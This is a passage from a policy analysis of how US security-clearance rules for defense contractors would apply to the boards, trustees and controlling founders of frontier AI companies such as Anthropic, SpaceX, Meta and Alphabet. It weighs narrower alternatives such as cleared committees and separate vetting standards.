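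But voting trustees hold power that belonged to a foreign owner, and the government has to approve them because the owner could otherwise hand its votes to a friend. Anthropic created Class T shares for its trustees, who did not take over anyone's shares, so there is no foreign owner for the government to guard against. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the arrangements as a way to keep trustees free of financial interest, so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

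Voting trustees help DCSA enforce its agreement with the company. Anthropic's trustees are instead supposed to consider the long-term benefit of humanity, and they might conclude that something the government wanted was dangerous.

The voting trust rules therefore give DCSA no legal basis for approving Anthropic's trustees unless a foreign interest gains power over the company. But the rules show that the government is willing to investigate trustees when it considers their control over a board important to security.

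### What clearing the trustees would add and cost

There is a good security argument for clearing the trustees. If they decide by majority, three people can choose most of the directors of a company that was expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. A foreign intelligence service that blackmailed those three could control that choice without buying any shares. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that choosing the five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Government investigators can look for hidden debts and foreign ties that the other trustees would probably miss, but the investigators would learn little about a candidate's judgment on AI.

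Cleared trustees with a need-to-know could also find out how well their directors were supervising classified work, and the board would no longer have to make the no-influence statement about them. At least one current trustee might be easy to clear. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defense, and many of its members hold clearances. If three of five trustees were cleared, every majority would include at least one of them.

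The main drawback of a clearance requirement is that the government would influence who became a trustee. DCSA is part of the Defense Department, which is in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, so the requirement would give the department a say in who oversaw the company. It could have this effect even if DCSA never refused anyone. Trustees choosing a new colleague would know that a prominent critic of military AI might face a long investigation and that courts rarely review a refusal, so they might choose a former official instead. Mowshowitz already thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and a clearance requirement would probably push it further in that direction.

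Delays would matter too, because the trust is so small. Before Stubbs joined in October, two of its five seats were empty, so two of the three remaining trustees could form a majority. If investigations kept seats empty for months, even fewer people would choose Anthropic's directors.

When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors. It did not mention independence from the government, so giving trustees security clearances would not contradict that description. But a trustee who could lose their clearance for opposing the Defense Department would find it harder to act independently in disputes with the department.

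In the whole-company case, clearing two of the directors the trust elects seems better than clearing the trustees. Those directors could examine classified work, and the trustees could still replace them but would not need government approval to hold their own seats. The argument for clearing trustees is stronger in the protected-weights case, because the directors they choose would decide how to secure the weights, whether to release them, and whether to sell the company.

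### A trustee who is not a US citizen

Suppose the trustees fill their empty seat with a Canadian economist who lives in Toronto. As a noncitizen, the economist would have to be excluded from access to classified information, and DCSA would also have to consider whether the appointment gave a foreign interest influence over the choice of directors.

In the cleared-subsidiary case, the economist could almost certainly serve with full powers. The subsidiary would exclude Anthropic, its parent, and DCSA could have the trust excluded too. The economist would have one vote in five on who sits on the board of a company that had already given up authority over the subsidiary's security. DCSA would ask about the economist's citizenship but probably wouldn't require more than the usual resolutions.

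In the whole-company case, Anthropic's board would probably have to exclude the economist by name or as part of the trust. The board could truthfully say that one of five trustees cannot choose a director alone. The economist could make the no-influence statement more convincing by staying out of decisions on Risk Reports for models that Anthropic had promised under classified contracts, and could still vote on directors.

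A second foreign trustee might also be acceptable, but a third would create a foreign majority on the body that elects most of the board. DCSA could then treat Anthropic as under foreign influence and ask for outside directors or a proxy agreement, even if the three trustees came from different countries and had never met before joining.

If DCSA decided that every trustee needed a clearance, the economist could not serve. The trust, which was created to benefit humanity, would have to choose its members from the roughly 4% of the world's population that lives in the United States, plus American citizens abroad.

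In the protected-weights case, the economist probably could not remain a trustee. Anthropic could keep the weights and the details of their security from the economist, who has no need to see either. It would be much harder to affirm that the economist had no influence over the protection of the weights, because a trustee's main job is to elect the directors who decide on it. If barred from those elections, the economist could do little except give advice. Congress could instead allow a minority of uncleared trustees, as long as at least three of the five had clearances. The economist could then keep the seat and the vote, but uncleared trustees could never form a majority on their own.

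## SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft: founder control and cleared subsidiaries

Elon Musk can cast his controlling votes at SpaceX without anyone else's agreement, whereas Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves before they can cast their company's votes. SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. The rule on leaders applies to Musk in three ways, as chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg holds the same three positions at Meta. Alphabet's founders control most of the votes but do not hold the top jobs, and Microsoft has no controlling shareholder.

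### Musk's votes and offices

SpaceX went public in June 2026 with two classes of voting shares. Class A shares, which the public bought, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's voting power after the offering at about 82%.

Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors by themselves (rounded up, so five on a board of eight). They can remove those five without giving a reason, by written consent and without a meeting or notice. Musk owns more than 90% of the Class B shares, so he could replace most of the board by signing a consent. His share of the general vote lets him choose the other directors too.

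The charter also requires a majority of the Class B votes to remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, so nobody can remove him without his own approval. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) that the Class B rights had no expiry date. It wanted them to end within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them.

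Musk holds most of his shares through a revocable trust of which he is a trustee. Based on the filing's share counts, the trust alone holds about 60% of the votes, so DCSA could arguably treat it as SpaceX's parent. That would change little, because Musk would still make the trust's decisions.

### What SpaceX tells investors about clearances

SpaceX tells investors that some of its contracts require facility clearances and cleared employees, and that the government can revoke clearances unilaterally. If it could not keep the necessary clearances, it might be unable to bid for or perform classified programs, and customers could end existing contracts. SpaceX must also maintain measures against foreign influence, which it does not describe in detail. These measures are probably among the milder ones, since Musk can outvote every foreign shareholder.

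A separate warning covers the loss of Musk himself, including through death, disability or his "inability or unwillingness" to continue. It doesn't mention the refusal or withdrawal of a clearance, so investors have to connect the two warnings themselves.

The filing uses "we" for SpaceX and its subsidiaries together, so it is unclear which company in the group holds a facility clearance. SpaceX presumably holds one itself, because it launches satellites for the military and intelligence agencies. If so, the merger put a frontier AI developer inside a company that was already cleared, which is close to the whole-company case. The merger did not make Grok's weights classified.

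The government would find it hard to do without SpaceX. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main national security launch program, and all five US missions carrying cargo or crew to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

### Why the board cannot exclude Musk

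Musk needs a clearance as both chief executive and chair, and could be excluded only as a shareholder. If he were excluded in that role, the board would have to make the no-influence statement about someone who could immediately dismiss most of the directors.

DCSA excludes parent companies that hold all of a subsidiary's votes, so voting control alone does not settle whether an owner needs a clearance. But an excluded parent hands over authority for security and leaves the subsidiary's own officers to run the business, whereas Musk runs SpaceX himself as an officer. A founder who resigned from both offices and stayed out of classified work would be much more like an excluded parent, and DCSA might accept that.

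A chief executive can affect classified work through decisions that require no classified information. SpaceX, for example, warns that it may put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, partly because it wants to build AI data centers in orbit. That choice could determine whether an intelligence agency gets a rocket.

Founders can also expose a contractor to foreign pressure through their other companies. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations by the social network X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, but Musk controlled both. A clearance investigation would examine ties like these, but a founder excluded by resolution would not undergo one.

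Musk reportedly has a Top Secret clearance, so the problem is hypothetical for now. If he lost it and kept his jobs, SpaceX would no longer meet the conditions for its facility clearance. If DCSA invalidated the facility clearance, customers would probably let existing contracts continue because they have few other rockets to use. A temporary waiver would not help for long, because Musk's control has no end date.

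### Three possible ways around the problem

#### Another senior management official

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president and chief operating officer, would be the obvious candidate for senior management official. The regulation does not require that official to have the title of chief executive, but it does require "ultimate authority over the facility's operations". The law firm Blank Rome quotes this definition in *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, a note warning that DCSA intends to hold these officials accountable. Shotwell does not have ultimate authority as long as Musk can overrule her.

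The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a company with several cleared sites to also have a clearance for its home office, at the highest level that any site holds. The home office needs its own senior management official, and that role would again fall to Musk. Giving the role at one site to that site's manager would therefore not keep Musk out of it at the home office, although the word "facility" might suggest a solution limited to one site.

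The wording therefore permits this solution only if Musk really gives up final authority over operations. The board could not force this by removing him as chief executive, because he controls the vote it would need.

#### A different chair

The easiest change, which the regulation permits, would be for Musk to hand the chairmanship to a director who already has a clearance or could get one. The Council of Institutional Investors wanted an independent chair for reasons unrelated to secrecy. But appointing a new chair would not change Musk's position as chief executive.

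If Musk gave up both offices, DCSA would still have to address his voting control. Foreign owners of defense contractors sometimes solve this problem with a proxy agreement, which lets cleared Americans vote the owners' shares. SpaceX's charter would make that difficult. With some exceptions, a Class B share becomes a Class A share if its owner transfers voting control over it "by proxy or otherwise", or makes a binding agreement about that control. Even a promise to DCSA about how Musk would vote might trigger the conversion.

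By the filing's share counts, converting all of Musk's Class B shares would cut his share of the votes from about 82% to about 35%. The remaining Class B shareholders would gain the right to elect five directors, and DCSA would have to start investigating those shareholders. SpaceX could amend the charter first to allow a proxy agreement, but only with Musk's consent.

#### A separate subsidiary

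The regulation's wording clearly permits this route. The subsidiary would have its own chief executive and chair, and Musk would not need to hold either post.

A cleared subsidiary would suit SpaceX's work on Grok better than its rocket business, but DCSA can exclude a parent company only if the parent itself needs no classified information. If SpaceX moved its classified AI work into a subsidiary but kept its classified launches, Musk would still be the chief executive of a cleared company.

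Moving the launches to a subsidiary would be a much bigger job. A company that signs a classified contract must hold a clearance even if only its subcontractors will see classified information, so SpaceX could not sign the contracts itself and pass the classified part to a subsidiary. SpaceX is almost always the lead contractor on its government work, so it would have to transfer those contracts, along with enough people and equipment to perform them. The launch pad at Vandenberg, in California, serves both national security missions and Starlink. A subsidiary able to operate on its own would need control of much of SpaceX's launch business, and Musk would have to give its officers full authority over security.

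### Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft

The table compares the four companies in the whole-company case. The details for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft are from 2025.

| Company | Voting control | Chief executive and chair | Who would probably need a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, about 82% | Musk holds both posts | Musk |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 60% | Zuckerberg holds both posts | Zuckerberg |
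| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together just over half | Sundar Pichai is chief executive; John Hennessy is chair | Pichai and Hennessy; DCSA would decide whether to clear or exclude Page and Brin |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Satya Nadella holds both posts | Nadella |

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of **Meta**, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. If Meta's board dismissed him because he could not get a clearance, he could elect new directors who would rehire him. Meta would be in much the same position as SpaceX, but it has less to lose because nearly all its revenue comes from advertising. It could turn down classified work and keep its chief executive.

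Meta's past practice also shows how a developer can supply the government without coming under the rule. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so an agency or cleared contractor can download them and run them on a classified network without telling Meta anything. Meta needs no clearance for that because it receives no classified information. In the protected-weights case, publishing weights would be the main problem, since Zuckerberg's power to publish a model is the kind of influence an excluded person would not be allowed to have.

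**Alphabet** would be easier to clear. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 but stayed on the board. Neither alone has a majority of the votes, so the board could make the no-influence statement about each of them more honestly than SpaceX's board could make it about Musk. The statement would still look weak if DCSA considered them together, because two longtime partners can agree more easily than a full board. Brin has also gone back to working on Google's Gemini models, which could matter more than his votes if it gave him authority over engineers on a classified contract.

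The rule fits **Microsoft** best. Each share has one vote, and the largest shareholders are fund managers that each own less than a tenth of the company, so DCSA would have little reason to list any of them as key management personnel. Nadella would need a clearance as both chairman and chief executive. If he lost it, the directors could appoint someone else, and no founder could reverse their decision. At SpaceX and Meta, the share structures that protect Musk and Zuckerberg from dismissal would also stop the boards from solving a clearance problem without their agreement.

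### What a cleared subsidiary does and what its parent gives up

Google created a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, in 2022 to sell its technology to American government bodies. Other industries use similar arrangements. For example, SpaceX lists Telesat Government Solutions, part of the satellite operator Telesat, as a rival's dedicated government business.

If Google Public Sector held the facility clearance and its parents did not, it would sign classified contracts in its own name. Its own senior management official would be responsible for security, and its cleared staff would install models on government networks, adapt them, and deal with failures. Its board would adopt the usual resolution acknowledging its parents' exclusion.

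The subsidiary has three parents, because Google belongs to XXVI Holdings, which belongs to Alphabet. DCSA would have to process all three for exclusion. Pichai, Page and Brin could then keep their posts and votes at Alphabet without clearances, as long as none of them had a job at the subsidiary that required one.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a parent and subsidiary in the same building may share security services if they sign a written agreement and DCSA approves it. They could use the same guards, for example, but the parent's staff still could not see classified material.

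Google would give up any say over how the subsidiary protected secrets and, under DCSA's template for corporate parents, over how it performed classified contracts. Google would keep control of its research, its commercial products and the money it invested in the subsidiary. Losing that say would be a small sacrifice because Google earns most of its revenue elsewhere.

The subsidiary would still depend on its parent for models. If Google stopped supporting the version of Gemini an agency was using, work on the classified contract would suffer even though nobody at Google had given the subsidiary an order. A supply agreement could reduce this risk by requiring Google to support particular versions for the length of the contract. The agreement would have to be specific, because an excluded parent could not learn the classified reasons a customer needed a change.

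Meta could set up a subsidiary like this without changing Zuckerberg's position, and Microsoft could do the same if its board preferred not to have the whole company cleared. SpaceX is the exception because the parent company itself does so much of the classified work.

### Models developed outside the United States

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is based in London and led by Demis Hassabis, who is British. The Code of Federal Regulations allows only companies organized under US law and located in the United States or its territories to hold a facility clearance, so DeepMind's British company could not qualify. Hassabis could not hold a personnel clearance either, unless he were also a US citizen.

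Neither fact matters when Google works through a cleared subsidiary. DeepMind researchers in London can train a model, and Google can pass the finished version to cleared Americans at the subsidiary. The researchers do not need to know which agency is using it or why. An agency might worry that someone abroad had hidden a flaw in the model, which would be a matter for testing and supplier checks. The rule on leaders covers people who run or influence the cleared company, and a foreign researcher at its excluded parent ordinarily does neither.

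If Google itself held the clearance, Hassabis would probably be on the list of key management personnel, because he runs one of its most important divisions. Google's board could keep him away from classified information fairly easily, but whether it could make the no-influence statement would depend on the contracts. If Google had sold an agency a finished model, he could do little to harm the contract afterwards, but if it had promised regular improvements, he could delay them or move the researchers responsible to other projects.

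Google could give a cleared executive in the United States full authority over models for classified customers, including the right to keep the necessary engineers. Hassabis would lose control of a small part of his laboratory's work. DCSA might find this harder to accept if nearly all the relevant experts were in London, because the American executive would have too few people to exercise that authority.

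The protected-weights case would be far more disruptive. An excluded director would have trouble only with the no-influence statement, but the head of a research laboratory also could not keep the promise of no access. Training a model produces its weights, and researchers have to run successive versions to find out what works. If a law applied the citizenship rule strictly, Google would have to move Gemini's development to the United States and put an American in charge, or stop developing it.

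Congress would have milder options, such as the export rules SpaceX already works under. These rules cover much of its rocket technology, so SpaceX must get US government authorization before sharing that technology with foreign employees. Congress could let AI developers apply for similar permission for named researchers, or it could accept background checks by the British government, which has its own clearance system. Either approach could let Hassabis keep his job, but US officials would have to approve the arrangement and could later withdraw their approval.

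If noncitizens needed individual permission to work with model weights, even a laboratory entirely within the United States could lose researchers while it waited for the government to decide. Grok's engineers work in Palo Alto, California, so SpaceX would not have to move them to another country. But the company tells investors that much of the talent for advanced technical jobs is international, and that it already has trouble recruiting, particularly for AI.

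## Who could still lead these companies

If OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet all held facility clearances themselves, the current rule would require clearances for only eight of their directors. Those eight are the five chief executives and the three chairs who do not also run the company. A law extending the rule to model weights would probably cover most of the people who direct or control these companies.

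### The count

The table counts each person once, even if they hold several posts. It leaves out vacant seats, the leaders of any new subsidiary, and security officials, who always need clearances. Alphabet's row includes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

"Excludable" means DCSA could probably accept an exclusion resolution. "Unresolved" means the answer depends on a decision DCSA has not published, on a power someone would have to give up, or on how Congress wrote a law.

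No protected-weights law exists, so the protected-weights column is based on the assumption that Congress would require clearances for the chief executive, the chair, the members of OpenAI's safety committee, and enough members of each governing body that the uncleared members could never form a majority.

| Company and people counted | Cleared subsidiary | Whole company | Protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
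| OpenAI: 11 directors of the company, the foundation or both | 8 excludable, 3 unresolved | 2 cleared, 6 excludable, 3 unresolved | At least 7 cleared, 4 unresolved |
| Anthropic: 6 directors, 4 trustees and 5 other founders | 15 excludable | 2 cleared, 8 excludable, 5 unresolved | At least 9 cleared, 6 unresolved |
| SpaceX: 8 directors | 1 cleared, 7 excludable | 1 cleared, 7 excludable | At least 4 cleared, 4 unresolved |
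| Meta: all directors | All excludable | 1 cleared, the rest excludable | At least half the board cleared, the rest unresolved |
| Alphabet: all directors, and Hassabis | All excludable | 2 cleared, 3 unresolved, the rest excludable | At least half the board cleared, the rest unresolved |

In the first two cases, OpenAI's three unresolved people are Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano and Paul Nakasone, because their committee can halt a model. Nakasone joined the committee in 2024 and is counted on the assumption that he is still a member. The number would rise if any of the other six ordinary directors also sat on the committee. In the protected-weights case, the company's board would need five cleared members out of nine, and the foundation's board would need six out of eleven. Clearing Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Kolter, Christiano, Nakasone and any two of the others would satisfy both requirements.

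Anthropic's nine would be Dario and Daniela Amodei, two more directors, two more founders and three trustees. In the whole-company case, the people at Anthropic whose status is unresolved are the five founders who help cast the Class F vote but have no board seat. At Alphabet, they are Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Demis Hassabis.

SpaceX is the only company whose chief executive would still need a clearance even with a cleared subsidiary, because the parent would still hold classified launch contracts. Anthropic already has a facility clearance and SpaceX presumably does too, so the whole-company column roughly describes their current position.

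Five of the 34 people counted at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would need clearances in the whole-company case, and at least 20 would in the protected-weights case. If they all applied and passed their investigations, the same people would still be in charge.

### What published proposals would require of leaders

Recent proposals for securing frontier AI focus more on staff than on boards. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in national security, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. Agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises that test a company's defenses, and help with "personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't mention the companies' directors or say whether vetting would lead to a clearance. A developer might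 therefore get some of the protection that cleared contractors receive without finding a sponsor or subjecting its leaders to the clearance rule.

The memorandum protects classified work by limiting what a company can do, regardless of who leads it. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Even if every member of OpenAI's safety committee held a clearance, the committee could therefore be unable to withdraw a model already in military use without the government's approval.

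Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* offers a more detailed vetting proposal, which would match the checks to the harm an employee's access could cause. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would face a review of their foreign contacts, travel and finances. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, including a long questionnaire, continuous checks and the government's clearance criteria. Just Security notes that the SL5 Task Force's security standard for AI is similarly graduated.

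The proposal covers employees and does not mention boards. A chief executive who could personally copy the weights would fall into the strictest group, but the company could avoid that by removing the access. An outside director who votes on the security budget but never logs in to any system would need no vetting. Like the first half of the exclusion resolution, the proposal deals with access, but it has no equivalent of the no-influence statement.

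Other proposals would regulate the company as a whole. RAND describes three possible systems for enforcing AI security: government standards for developers of high-risk models, a federal program that authorizes developers for government use, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. It also outlines a fourth, in which companies regulate themselves with help from government intelligence and expertise. The federal authorization program most resembles a facility clearance because developers would have to join it to do government business. RAND distinguishes the four by who enforces the standards, and any of them could include a rule on leaders.

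OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for public institutions that can evaluate frontier models and keep policymakers informed. It argues that no single lab, company or interest group should decide how fast AI develops. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published it on June 2, 2026, alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The institutions OpenAI proposes would judge a company by its models, so they could do their job without investigating its directors.

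*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting independent examiners inside the companies, as the government already does at major banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months, with stronger safeguards at each level, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The framework compares the examiners to the Pentagon staff who work inside contractors' factories. Under this plan, the government would monitor leaders' conduct instead of investigating their backgrounds.

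The White House and Just Security come closest to the clearance rule, but neither applies it to directors. A law requiring AI companies' directors to hold clearances to protect commercial model weights would therefore go well beyond both, even though the rules for contractors already contain the wording.

### Who would be more likely to get the posts

A clearance requirement would influence appointments even before the government had refused anyone. Boards want to fill empty seats quickly with people who are sure to qualify, so they would tend to avoid candidates whose investigations might be slow or end in refusal.

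Clearance rules would exclude noncitizens first. According to figures that Just Security cites, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates the effect of a citizenship rule, because many of them have presumably become citizens and some are Americans who studied abroad. But citizens with parents, former colleagues or investments in other countries would still have to explain those connections. The effect would probably be strongest for directors and trustees chosen for their technical knowledge, who are also best able to question what a company's engineers tell them.

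International business experience brings similar complications. Anthropic said that Vas Narasimhan, whom its trust appointed to the board, had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. An AI company has good reason to want that experience, but few people gain it without working with foreign governments, partners and subsidiaries. A board choosing between two such candidates might pick the one with fewer foreign ties.

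Former officials would have an advantage. Many have been through a background investigation, know what the questionnaire covers, and have arranged their finances and travel accordingly. Some may still hold a clearance. A board could also reasonably prefer them because they would be useful on a committee that reviews classified work.

In the whole-company case, the requirement would have little effect. Five of the eight mandatory posts belong to chief executives, whom companies rarely choose from a list of outsiders, and noncitizens could still fill the excludable seats. A company might have a divided board, with Americans handling security and everyone else handling the commercial business. In the protected-weights case, the requirement would apply to at least 20 of 34 people at three companies and could change what kinds of people govern frontier AI.

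### Former officials at AI companies today

AI companies are already hiring former officials. Nakasone, who once led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, and Dan Driscoll became an adviser to the company two months after resigning as Army secretary. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also recruited Ball, a former White House AI adviser, to run a team working on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

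The clearance rule explains little of this trend. Of these five people, only Nakasone is a director, and even his seat on the safety committee wouldn't necessarily require a clearance. The rule generally doesn't apply to advisers. If it were causing the trend, we would expect to find former officials in the posts that always require a clearance, but none of the eight people in those posts came from a military or intelligence career.

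Government business is a better explanation. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires significant officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and increase its sales to agencies (*OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, 2026). In late 2024 the company also partnered with Anduril, a defense firm, to help counter drones.

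Fear of spies is another reason AI companies hire people with security backgrounds. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI. Some companies also want national security expertise in their governance. Anthropic, for example, lists it among the fields from which it wants trustees, along with AI safety, public policy and social enterprise.

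A clearance requirement would still strengthen the trend, which has critics. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* argued that OpenAI should not use worries about AI safety to push through Nakasone's appointment. Lee thought Driscoll's new job could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. The concern would be greater for a board made up largely of former officials, because its members would supervise sales to agencies where they had spent their careers and still had friends.

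### The case for the rule

Supporters can point out that foreign intelligence services are already trying to get into these companies. Constantin's summary mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic told investors that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to try. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

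Directors have to decide how much to spend on security. Isolated networks and background checks are expensive and slow down research, so a board that knows only what the newspapers report may conclude that the security staff are exaggerating the threat. A cleared director with a need to know could read what the government has learned about who is targeting the company and how. The rule also makes one named person, the senior management official, accountable for security and requires a yearly certificate from them.

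Opponents can reply that a company doesn't need a cleared board to receive a warning. The White House memorandum lets agencies share threat intelligence with willing companies and doesn't require a facility clearance. Agencies could brief a few security staff, or remove the secret details and give the whole board a summary. Opponents can add that making the senior management official answer to DCSA does little for the public. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well AI companies are governed because they have to disclose so little. The public wouldn't learn more from a confidential certificate to a defense agency.

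The first reply is only partly convincing. If only the chief executive's staff have seen the evidence, the directors have to trust the people they are supposed to supervise. That is a good reason to clear some directors, but not to require that every influential person be cleared or excluded.

### The case against it

The main objection is that the government would gain a veto over people whose job is to check the company, and sometimes to refuse what the government wants from it. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and someone appointed for that reason is likely to annoy officials eventually.

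The current administration has shown that it will use security powers to influence AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The government had already tried one such control on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, in any country, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation.

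Supporters can use the same example to argue that a government able to stop a company's main products in one day already has far more power than a clearance decision would give it. They can also point out that the government approves nearly everyone who applies for a clearance. This argument is reasonable for chief executives but less persuasive for independent overseers. Anthropic could negotiate over the export order as a company, with customers and journalists watching, but a trustee who failed an investigation would face the government alone and might prefer to resign quietly.

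The second objection is that the rule would keep excluded overseers ignorant. This problem is growing as the government keeps more information about frontier models secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a June 2026 executive order provides for the government to preview certain models before anyone else, and that a classified threshold determines which ones. An uncleared member of a safety committee might learn that the government had asked to see a model but not which capability worried it.

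Supporters of the rule can correctly answer that the secrets would exist without it, and that a clearance lets an overseer see them. But a clearance also makes the overseer more dependent on the government's approval, which was the first objection. An overseer who is excluded stays independent but knows less. The present rule offers no way to be both informed and independent, so the best argument for changing it would be an alternative that does.

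### Narrower designs

Congress or the Defense Department could apply a narrower rule to AI companies.

| Design | What it would protect | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only the chief executive and security officials | Daily handling of secrets; one accountable person | Directors depend on the chief executive's account; owners and boards keep their influence |
| Clear a committee of the board | The board's ability to check that account | The government influences who can join; uncleared directors may be able to overrule the committee |
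| Create a separate vetting standard with an independent appeal | The weights, against theft and foreign pressure; overseers, against unfair refusals | Those who pass still cannot read classified reports; much depends on who runs the vetting |

#### Only the chief executive and security officials

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for its licensees is already close to this design. The design would reduce the number of directors who must hold clearances at the five AI companies from eight to five. Taylor, Daniela Amodei and John Hennessy could chair their boards without clearances, and so could a noncitizen. The Defense Department could make most of this change by rewriting its own manual. It would also have to stop requiring exclusion resolutions for everyone else. Otherwise, boards would still have to sign the no-influence statement.

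Contracts could partly replace that statement. If an agency had its own copy of a model that the company could not switch off, an uncleared board could do much less damage to the agency's operations. The board could still assign too few engineers to the contract or refuse to renew it, but the agency can deal with those risks by paying for guaranteed support and keeping a second supplier. This design therefore seems adequate for a developer with a few classified contracts. It would not protect the model's weights, because directors could still publish or sell them. It also would not help a company whose chief executive cannot get a clearance and cannot be dismissed.

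#### A cleared committee

Clearing two independent directors at each of the five companies, in addition to the chief executives and chairs, would bring the total to as many as 18 people. Each company would then have enough cleared people for a committee like those at defense contractors, and most directors, trustees and founders would never have to apply for clearance. The government could influence the choice of committee members but not of the whole board.

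The design works only if a refusal doesn't leave the committee empty. A board could nominate more candidates than there are places, so that officials could not gain control of the committee by rejecting one critic. It could also reserve a place for someone acceptable to the body meant to check management, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee. That person could at least tell uncleared colleagues that something was wrong, even if they couldn't say what it was.

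For weights, the difficulty is deciding whether the full board can overrule the committee on a sale or release. If it can, an uncleared majority still controls the weights, but if it can't, a few government-approved directors control the company's most important decisions.

#### A separate vetting standard

Congress could instead create a test for AI companies that is separate from access to classified information. The checks could scale with a person's access, as Just Security suggests, and also cover the directors and trustees who decide on releases, sales and security budgets. They would not have to exclude foreigners. Under one provision of US arms export rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled technical data. The provision allows certain transfers if the employer screens people for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there or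 continuing business ties. A British laboratory head or a Canadian trustee could pass a test like that.

The appeal would be the hardest part to design. California law gives job candidates the right to request a copy of certain investigative reports about them. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect sources and leave the formal decision to the company. But few boards would appoint someone against an official warning, and a rejected director could not answer evidence they had never seen. An appeal would help the director only if the person hearing it could read the whole file and overturn the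 recommendation.

That person would also have to be independent of the officials whose plans the director might oppose. A technical agency might not be independent enough to run the program. Staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Judges, or a panel whose members serve fixed terms and cannot be dismissed over a decision, would be harder to pressure.

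This design fits the protected-weights case best because it deals with blackmail and foreign influence without limiting control of the weights to Americans whom the Defense Department approves. Its weakness is that passing the test would not entitle anyone to read classified threat reports, so each company would still need a few cleared directors to read them.

Independent examiners could be added to any of these designs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic indicated in its filing that it would accept evaluators inside the company without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Examiners could notice that a board was neglecting security whether or not its members had clearances, and the government would not have to approve the directors. They would be less useful against a director who was secretly working for a foreign intelligence service, because they could not tell from a vote to cut the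 security budget why the director had cast it.
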